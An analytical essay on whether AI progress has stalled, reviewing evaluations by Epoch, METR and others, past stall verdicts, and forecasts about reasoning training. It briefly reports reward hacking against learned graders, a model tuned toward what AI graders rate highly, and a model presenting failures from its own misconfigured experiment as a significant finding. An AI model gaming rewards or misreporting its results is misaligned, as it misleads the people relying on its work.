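Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own employees' jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

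Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limits too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. The code worked, but a careful researcher would have suspected the setup first. Fable 5.1 had a similar problem with design. It had many examples of Epoch's style but made a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

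The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capability index.

METR found a similar weakness when it added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the poor results did not surprise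 him. In the update that included these results, Kinniment and colleagues also reported rapid improvement.

Research combines both kinds of work. CRUX, a Princeton project described in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), had agents do research and write papers, which human authors graded and rejected. The agents could handle the engineering but struggled with other critical parts. A second model using different tools failed in the same ways, so poor tools probably don't fully explain the failures.

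Tools can matter a lot elsewhere, particularly for reasoning models. MINT Research also describes an ARC puzzle test on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%. That score understated the model's ability because the official setup deleted its private reasoning after every action. When testers kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of cutting it off, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

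### Why checkable work improves faster

Reasoning training needs a score for every attempt. A program can score code or mathematics within seconds, and a developer can repeat this millions of times. But it might take a year to see whether a new research direction works, and even then people may disagree about whether the researcher chose well or was just lucky.

A developer can substitute a model that predicts human opinion, but DeepSeek found that long training against one leads to reward hacking. Current products may have a similar problem. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

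An automatic score isn't enough, though. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, has an objective score. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement now takes very roughly $2,500 of human labor. It then spent more than $10,000 on agents. From these preliminary runs, it estimated the agents' "expenditure horizon" at between $0 and $3,000. Spending $3,000 on human labor would produce about a 1% improvement.

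The way these models are trained may explain this. Each attempt at a better training method requires a training run, so practice takes far more compute than with school problems. Good ideas are also rare in a contest that people have worked on for a long time, so many groups of attempts would contain no success to reinforce.

In OpenAI's November figures, as reported by EconoTimes, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve finished models. This gap doesn't follow a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work either, because a company can test such code automatically, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy takes some judgment. The coding tasks may have been longer or more complicated. Checkability is one influence on where gains appear, along with task length,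 the resources practice requires and how often a model succeeds to begin with.

### Does reasoning training help with open-ended work?

The cleanest evidence comes from the training stages of DeepSeek-R1. The second stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning questions alone, raised the AIME score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval score for general requests by about 6, so training on checkable problems helped somewhat with other work. The last two stages, which went beyond reasoning questions, added 32 points on AlpacaEval. In early 2025, at least, a developer got much more improvement on general requests by training for them directly than by training on reasoning alone.

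More recent results come from the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder reports that the projects are worth $144,000 in total and came from 358 freelancers. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version.

| System | Share of projects completed to a professional standard |
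|---|---|
| Best agent when the index launched | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 6 projects to about 38 in eight months. No program could have graded this work, so the improvement suggests that progress isn't limited to mathematics and code. But the newer models also had better tools, and the index doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning training rather than stronger base models or direct training on similar work.

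Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index and two others and found their tasks well defined and largely self-contained. A freelancer receives a brief and some files, while an employee often has to find out what the problem is, whom to ask and which of several conflicting instructions matters most. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but they don't expect the scores to show that it can take over a whole profession.

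Models may be better at creative work than the failed charts suggest. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with readers. In one attempt, it made a video that he judged to be near the level of a human expert. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning one as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds important gaps, which he says are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. Unlike Epoch's designer, who needed a particular chart, Mollick left the model free to choose something it was good at.

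### How careful observers come to disagree

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January 2026 prediction that the best 50% time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half of that. She didn't take the exact number literally, but she concluded that her forecast was much too cautious. Naam looked at what agents reliably finish inside companies and concluded that the forecasts were far too high. They could both be right, because they looked at different tasks.

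The same split can appear among people using a single product. Mowshowitz found Fable 5.2 no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends Fable for long, complex or difficult tasks. Someone who mainly asks for recipes and polite emails would see no progress between the two, because the earlier model already did those things well. Saturated benchmarks hide progress in the same way, but users may not notice that their own tasks have become too easy to show improvement.

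Progress can also go unnoticed while a model still fails at a task. If a report has to meet ten requirements before an employer can use it, a model that goes from meeting three to meeting seven is much better, but the employer still has to fix or reject every report. Going from nine to ten may then look like a sudden leap. Epoch saw this with basic charts. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from its test and now partly automates it.

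In an October issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that AI could not yet do Epoch's jobs, but that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Only the second finding measures change over time, which is needed to tell whether progress has stalled. Models have been tested at least twice on both OpenAI's internal tasks and the freelance projects, and their scores on both rose steeply. METR's staff have so far rated the usefulness of AI-designed evaluations only once, at zero, so that rating cannot show whether models are improving at that work.

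## Past verdicts that progress had stalled, and what followed

Since 2022, people have announced several times that AI progress had stalled, and enough time has passed to check the older announcements. Those who doubted a particular ingredient or product often had good evidence. But the broader claim that AI capability as a whole would stop improving has been wrong in every case where a year or so has passed.

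### The wall of 2022

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, and all current language models rely on it. OpenAI's researchers had found that language models predict text better as developers add data and computing power. Marcus replied that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that the trend might not last. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which greater size no longer helped much with truthfulness, reasoning or common sense.

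He also pointed out that GPT-3, given a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, continued it by writing that the person was now dead. His other example was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map every time, in which a conventional rule-based program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1.

The essay's point about reasoning has held up worst. Wei and colleagues had published their results on chain-of-thought prompting two months before the essay, so some of the apparent limit came from how people had been prompting the models. A reader commented on Marcus's newsletter that GPT-4 followed in March 2023, a year after the essay. In *GPT-5*, a later review of OpenAI's releases, Wildeford recalls that GPT-4 did very well on a bar exam and became a useful assistant for programmers.

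Marcus's doubts about reliability have held up much better. In October 2026, OpenAI's own coding agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of their four- to eight-hour tasks without help. He also argued that scale would not be enough, and wanted developers to combine neural networks with the rule-following methods of ordinary software. Reasoning training partly fits that advice, since ordinary programs grade the answers. But the neural network still does the reasoning itself, in text, which isn't the hybrid he had in mind.

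In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus describes the essay as an argument that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nobody has refuted that argument, because developers stopped relying on scale alone. But it is a much narrower claim than the title's, and it is compatible with years of rapid progress.

### The pretraining reports of November 2024

Two months after o1-preview was released, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024, Reuters) reported that leading companies had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to outdo GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early champion of scaling, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A large training run could cost tens of millions of dollars, and researchers might wait months to learn how good the model was. Companies had also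 used up the easily accessible data.

Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* relays a claim by OpenAI employees that Orion, the company's next large model, was better than its predecessor at language but perhaps not at coding.

Most of the Reuters article was about a new way companies had found to improve models, by letting them think longer, so it was not a verdict on AI as a whole. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

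PC Gamer's headline, *Open AI co-founder reckons AI training has hit a wall*, refers to AI training in general, but the article explains that Sutskever was talking about pretraining. CFG, a European think tank, objected in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that pretraining is only one part of development.

The headline claim that progress had stalled proved wrong within about five weeks. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, with benchmark results that Wildeford describes as well beyond what people had expected, although he found the release itself slow and underwhelming by comparison. DeepSeek published R1 a month later. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising by about 15 points a year.

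Sutskever's own claim was much more accurate. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Additional pretraining made it more capable than GPT-4o, but o1 was already ahead of both without that extra pretraining. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved until 2026. This could be because bigger models would have disappointed or because OpenAI used its chips for something else. Either way, pretraining contributed little to OpenAI's progress for over a year after Sutskever spoke.

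It picked up again in 2026, so a plateau in one ingredient can be real and still be temporary.

Sutskever had a stake in the question because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining. A year later he was still skeptical, predicting that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform their capabilities (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview*, 2025). Evidence from 2026 partly supports him, because OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster without a matching speedup in measured capabilities. However, in 2024 he called the 2010s the age of scaling, while in 2025 he placed that age between 2020 and 2025.

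### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple raised doubts about reasoning models in particular. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the questions in training. They noted that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better. They therefore turned to four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust:

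- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. With *n* of each color, this takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
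- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. To isolate the effect of reasoning, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions matched or beat the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, reasoning helped. On the largest ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a general way to solve planning problems, and that longer reasoning could improve their results only up to a limit.

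Lawsen (2025) replied to Apple's paper within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. His clearest objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had tested such cases and counted the models as failing them, so those results are not evidence of weak reasoning.

He also objected that the Tower of Hanoi tests how much a model can write. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit allows solutions for 12 or 13 disks at most. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, as he acknowledged, so the limit can't have caused those failures. He suggested that models stop early to keep their answers short, and cited an output in which a model wrote that it would do so.

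A third possible cause is an accumulation of small errors. Lawsen gives the formula, though he doubts that it explains the results. If each token is correct with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the solution, the chance of a perfect answer of *T* tokens is *p* raised to the power *T*:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Success if *p* = 99.99% | Success if *p* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
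| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | practically 0 |

Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success. A 50% chance becomes 25%, then 6%, then 0.4%. Accuracy can therefore collapse with two or three more disks, even if the model knows the method and its error rate per move stays the same. Lawsen doubts the formula because it doesn't allow for a model adapting. The formula also doesn't explain why the models wrote less near the collapse.

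To test whether models could produce the method, Lawsen asked several for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, and he had to correct mistakes in his first draft. The test is also easier than it looks, since this program is a standard exercise in programming courses and probably appears many times in the models' training data.

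Part of Apple's result still holds despite these objections. The early-2025 models could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand, and Shojaee and colleagues report that even giving them the algorithm did not help. This limits their practical use, because one uncorrected error can make the result of a long task useless. But the study tested a few models at one point in time, so it couldn't show whether models were still improving. By February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time, which requires completing many steps without a fatal error.

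### The reception of GPT-5

Many people expected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to be a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote about their disappointment in The New Yorker. In a blog post about that article, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, he asked whether AI was already about as good as it would be for a while.

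He noted that GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. Marcus, whom he interviewed, said he had not heard many companies call the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024.

Newport argued that pretraining had produced the big leaps up to GPT-4 and then faltered, and that companies had switched to post-training, which he compared to tuning a car instead of building a more powerful one. He expected this to bring better products but no more large leaps. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* similarly speculates that GPT-5's reasoning mode might only be a way to query existing models repeatedly.

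Newport's history was largely correct, but he wrongly assumed that post-training could bring only small gains. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI got from GPT-4o to GPT-5 through post-training alone, and GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4o on every broad measure of capability.

GPT-5 seemed like a small step partly because of OpenAI's release schedule. It came 29 months after GPT-4 but less than four months after o3, so regular users had already seen most of the improvement. The petition isn't good evidence of whether progress had stalled, because people can prefer an older model for its manner even when a newer one is more capable.

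A disagreement in the comments under Newport's post shows how much depended on which model people used. A specialist with a PhD called ChatGPT terrible at nearly everything in their field, but had been using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the models their employer paid for. After another reader recommended GPT-5's reasoning mode, the specialist tried it on a problem from work. The answer was possibly better than the old model's would have been, but still mostly confident nonsense with fake references.

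Programmers noticed a change within months. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where incremental improvements suddenly let the models solve many harder coding problems. The best ECI score also rose as fast in the ten months after GPT-5 as in the eleven months before it.

So Newport's prediction failed for coding almost immediately. His observation that the gains had become more concentrated has held up better, because the models of 2026 are much better at tasks whose results a program can check than at open-ended research.

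### The verdicts of 2026

Two of the bleakest recent verdicts are mainly about money. Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Slowing Down*, argues that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. Companies have planned data centers that would draw 190 gigawatts, and Nvidia's chief executive puts the cost at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. Zitron concludes that the total would be between $9.5 trillion and $15 trillion, and he doubts that lenders can supply that much. Multiplying his own figures gives $15 trillion to $19 trillion, so his error understates his case.

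In November, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the bubble was finally bursting. Over six months, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29%, Oracle's 35%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, 54%. He had been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, but he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

Share prices have so far moved in the direction that both men predicted. Other economic evidence is mixed. Quartz, reporting on Stanford HAI's AI Index, cites an estimate that AI has added only 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth. According to the index itself, AI companies' revenue is growing at historically fast rates, while their computing costs are also reaching record levels.

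None of these figures measures what the models can do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new ECI record, four days before Marcus published his post. Marcus also criticizes the technology, mainly for unreliability and poor instruction-following, but he allows that models may be improving and argues that they may not improve fast enough to justify the investment. He could be right about that even if progress continues at its present rate.

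Marcus cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. If investors stop paying for such projects, technical progress could still slow later, for reasons unrelated to the limits of reasoning training. A slowdown of this kind would not show up in new models after only a few weeks of falling share prices, so it is too early to check the November verdicts on this point.

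The panel behind Stanford's AI100 report, also from November, did not, by contrast, say that progress had stalled. Constantin's article was headlined with the claim that scaling was "running out of road", and the panel did find that scaling faced limits. But in the first of its 12 main findings, all listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel added that these limits are shifting the frontier toward reasoning and test-time compute. In the last, it described the pace of the past five years as unprecedented. If that pace continues, the panel expects the next five to be just as surprising.

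The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time people read it. Later that month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that the proof and a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research alarmed many people in the industry. Such a proof would be surprising if progress had stalled, although a single result is little evidence of the average rate of progress.

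### Optimistic forecasts that missed

People who predicted fast progress have been wrong too. Marcus's 2022 essay opens with a well-known example from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better at reading scans within five years. By 2022, according to Marcus, AI had not replaced a single radiologist. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* says that almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk promised fully self-driving cars within about a year.

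Ryan Greenblatt's review of his own expectations is more useful, because he gave numbers. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, recalls that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, since companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. He had thought it plausible that the best models would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. They did not. These were his estimates of how quickly the horizon was doubling:

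| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Historical average | 210 days |
| 2024 | 185 days |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days |
| His forecast for the next two years | 170 days |

By this measure progress had sped up by about 50%, far less than he had thought possible. He added that the data could also fit a one-off jump with o3, followed by a return to nearly the old rate. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. But the steady trend made him more confident that fairly fast progress would last, and he did not conclude that progress was stalling.

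The best models passed eight hours about six months later, judging by METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was then faster than Greenblatt's new forecast, at least at first. From November 2025 to April 2026, METR's best estimate grew three and a half times, whereas a doubling every 170 days would have less than doubled it. These measurements are too uncertain to judge his forecast precisely, but he seems to have been too optimistic in early 2025 and too cautious that August.

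Anthropic made the boldest forecast that is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 statement that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defined powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, repeated in August 2025 that companies would be able to build such a system by the end of 2026. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, a reply to pessimism about GPT-5, quotes Clark but rejects his timetable.

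The deadline has not quite passed, and AI has now solved mathematics problems that would make any mathematician famous. But Anthropic's definition covers most disciplines, and the best public models still fall short of an ordinary employee's standard on much open-ended work. Anthropic will probably miss the deadline unless the companies' unreleased models are far better at such work.

### What the cases have in common

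In the technical cases, people used accurate evidence to conclude, or let others conclude, that progress had stalled, but the evidence didn't measure how fast the best models were improving overall. Pretraining gains had shrunk, models made mistakes in long puzzles, and GPT-5 was a modest step up from o3. Epoch's 2025 forecast of a slowdown had a similar problem. Growth in reasoning compute did slow, as Epoch expected, but capability kept rising.

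Developers had other ways to make progress, and in two cases the most important one was already public. Chain-of-thought prompting was two months old when Marcus published his 2022 essay, and o1-preview was two months old when Sutskever's remarks appeared. Greenblatt's early expectations, by contrast, were too high, because he thought that rapid growth in reinforcement learning might speed up overall progress more than it did.

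The next verdict of a stall may be right even though these were wrong. These cases are famous partly because people quote a skeptic for years after the next model proves them wrong, while correct predictions of a modest slowdown attract less attention. By the rough measure of Epoch's index, someone who predicted a pause on the day GPT-4 came out would have been right for almost a year, but none of the well-known technical verdicts above dates from then.

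Counting failed predictions can also mislead. If someone announces a lasting stall every year and one begins in the tenth year, the tenth announcement is correct despite the nine failures before it. Any technology that eventually stalls will have a history like this if enough people keep predicting it.

Forecasts made on a fixed schedule would give a fairer sample, because nobody chooses them for being memorable. AI100 comes close, since a panel answers the same questions every five years. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announces a talk in which the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, revisits the 2021 predictions and asks why even insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. That sample suggests forecasters were too cautious, but it covers only one five-year period, when progress was unusually fast.

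## Does a method's youth count against a verdict of stall?

Many people who reject the claim that AI progress has stalled do so because reasoning training is new. Dario Amodei made the best-known version of this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. As chief executive of Anthropic, he had inside knowledge of the method and a stake in its success.

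Amodei described three ways a company can improve a model. It can spend more on the same training. For illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. It can also make training more efficient, so that a model that solves 40% costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Occasionally, it can add a new kind of training, which has its own curve relating spending to performance and starts at the low-spending end. Amodei wrote that with reinforcement learning, companies were "very early on the scaling curve". He said that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions or billions.

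That winter, other writers extended the argument. If R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million and the richest companies could afford $1 billion, those companies could spend a thousand times more. DeepSeek had used a simple version of the method, so researchers could probably still find many improvements. Developers could also use a model to produce some of the training material, by keeping its correct solutions and training the next model on them.

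As a reply to the verdict of a stall, the argument has four premises:

1. Reasoning training is new.
2. New methods begin far below their limits.
3. Until a method nears its limits, it brings quick gains.
4. A record this short cannot show a plateau.

### How much room was left

Chain-of-thought prompting is nearly five years old and o1-preview just over two, so how new the method is depends on which one you count from. But its age matters less than how many more times companies can multiply their spending on it. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases. If spending grew as fast as it did from o1 to o3, a company would use up all three in a year. If it grew fourfold a year, they would last five years. A two-year-old method may therefore have almost no room left for further increases, or it may have most of that room left.

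In January 2025, spending on reinforcement learning still had a lot of room to grow. Epoch AI cautioned that Amodei's dollar figures might be hypothetical, and that he could presumably only guess what other companies were spending. But the figures were realistic for at least one model. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $200,000 at Epoch's assumed rate of $2 an hour.

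Companies have since used much of that room. By July 2025, xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Anthropic may have more room left. Most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total to train, which is at most about 170 times Epoch's estimate for R1's reinforcement learning. The premise that the method was far below its limits was well supported in early 2025, but each large increase in compute has weakened it.

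Amodei called this easy period a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models, and he expected it to end soon as spending rose. It hasn't clearly ended. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI and Meta were 5 to 7 points below the record. That gap is wider than the 3 points between R1 and o1 in January 2025, but not enormous. However, companies that are behind can train on the leaders' outputs, so their success doesn't show that the method is still cheap at the frontier.

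Even a new training method can also stop working while a company still has plenty of money to spend. DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards and tree search while developing R1, and gave up on both. People who say that new methods have a long way to go are usually thinking of the ones that succeeded. Experiments give better evidence than newness that reasoning training has room to improve. OpenAI's curve had not visibly flattened after a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling in their own experiments by changing the training recipe.

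### Was the speedup temporary?

If low initial spending explains the quick gains, they should end when spending catches up. Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* that the gains had already been less dramatic than some people expected.

A forecast from early 2026 applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every seven months before 2024 and about every three and a half months since. The forecaster expected seven-month doublings to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' compute. Even after that slowdown, horizons would stay about 11 times longer than under the old trend, because two years at the faster pace produce 3.4 extra doublings.

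The forecast can be compared with what happened. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was 4.9 hours. A year later, the two rates would give:

| Doubling time | Expected horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours |
| 3.6 months | 49 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report on METR's November update. According to the update, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and time horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon is much closer to the fast trend. It also matches the optimistic end of Cotra's January forecast, in which she gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be under about 15 hours by the end of the year and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40.

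This comparison is rough. The interval for Opus 4.5 extended to 10.4 hours, and from there even doubling every seven months would lead to 34 hours. METR also added much longer tasks in November, so the results for the two dates come from different tests.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's calculations while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

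Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Tasks barely get harder for the models as the human time rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast early doublings may reflect models moving through this easier range. That cannot explain the growth since August 2025, because METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, well above that range.

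The capability index does not show the predicted slowdown either. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, about where Epoch's trend line stood in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 6 points above the line in November. Naam did find much slower growth in the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work. Models also appear to have improved at designing evaluations, which is a kind of judgment work. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but according to Newsroom America, models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar."

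The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, though the forecast allows another year. In early 2025, supporters of the argument from youth thought that within two years AI would probably answer research-level mathematics questions and outperform people on coding tasks that take several hours. AI answered such mathematics questions ahead of schedule. Whether it outperforms people on the coding tasks depends on the test, since OpenAI's agents still finish fewer than half of the company's two- to four-hour tasks without help.

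Progress may stay fast for reasons other than the method's youth. METR attributes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better models. He thinks some of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example, which is what one would expect from a young method. But AI's help with research could keep progress fast even after reasoning training had matured.

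According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson agrees that the speedup rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but he thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. Anthropic redacted most of the relevant evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether good ideas are still easy to find or AI is helping researchers find harder ones.

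### When one method runs out

People often picture technical progress as a series of S-curves. A method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and by then another method has started to improve. If AI works this way, reasoning training could reach its limit without causing a general stall. 2024 seems to fit this pattern, since o1 arrived just as companies were reporting disappointing results from pretraining.

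But the same events also fit a less reassuring story. Perhaps companies narrowly avoided a slowdown because a second method happened to be ready at the right time. The two stories differ in what they assume about when the next method arrives. Suppose that every method adds 28 points to the capability index at 14 points a year and then adds nothing more:

| Time between the start of one method and the next | Average gain per year | Time without progress per method |
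|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14 points | none |
| 3 years | 9.3 points | 1 year |
| 4 years | 7 points | 2 years |

All three rows are successions of S-curves, but two of them contain long stalls. Real methods overlap more than these curves do. OpenAI's pretraining improved rapidly again in 2026 while companies continued to scale up reinforcement learning, so one method does not have to end before another contributes.

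There are reasons to expect a successor fairly soon. Once the current method stops working well, companies will have a much stronger incentive to develop alternatives than they have now. The necessary research may already exist, just as most of the research behind o1 existed by the end of 2022. One candidate is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it.

The timing is less encouraging. Almost two years passed between those early papers and the first public reasoning model, and few readers in 2022 could have known which papers would matter most. Frontier models have also barely improved before, for almost a year after GPT-4. One shift from pretraining to reasoning training is too little evidence to estimate how long the next shift would take.

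### What a short record can show

METR explains why it does not fit S-curves to its time horizons. The early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so when the data cover only that part, tiny differences in them lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Here is an invented example in which the horizon initially doubles in each period:

| Periods elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
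|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four periods, the lowest and highest of the three curves differ by only about 15%. That gap is too small to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's, whose interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to more than 60. By the tenth period, one curve is 11 times higher than another.

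This supports the premise that a short record can't show how close a method is to its ceiling. But the premise weakens optimistic forecasts as much as pessimistic ones. Two years of steady gains are compatible with a high ceiling, a low one or none at all, so extending the trend for five more years is a guess.

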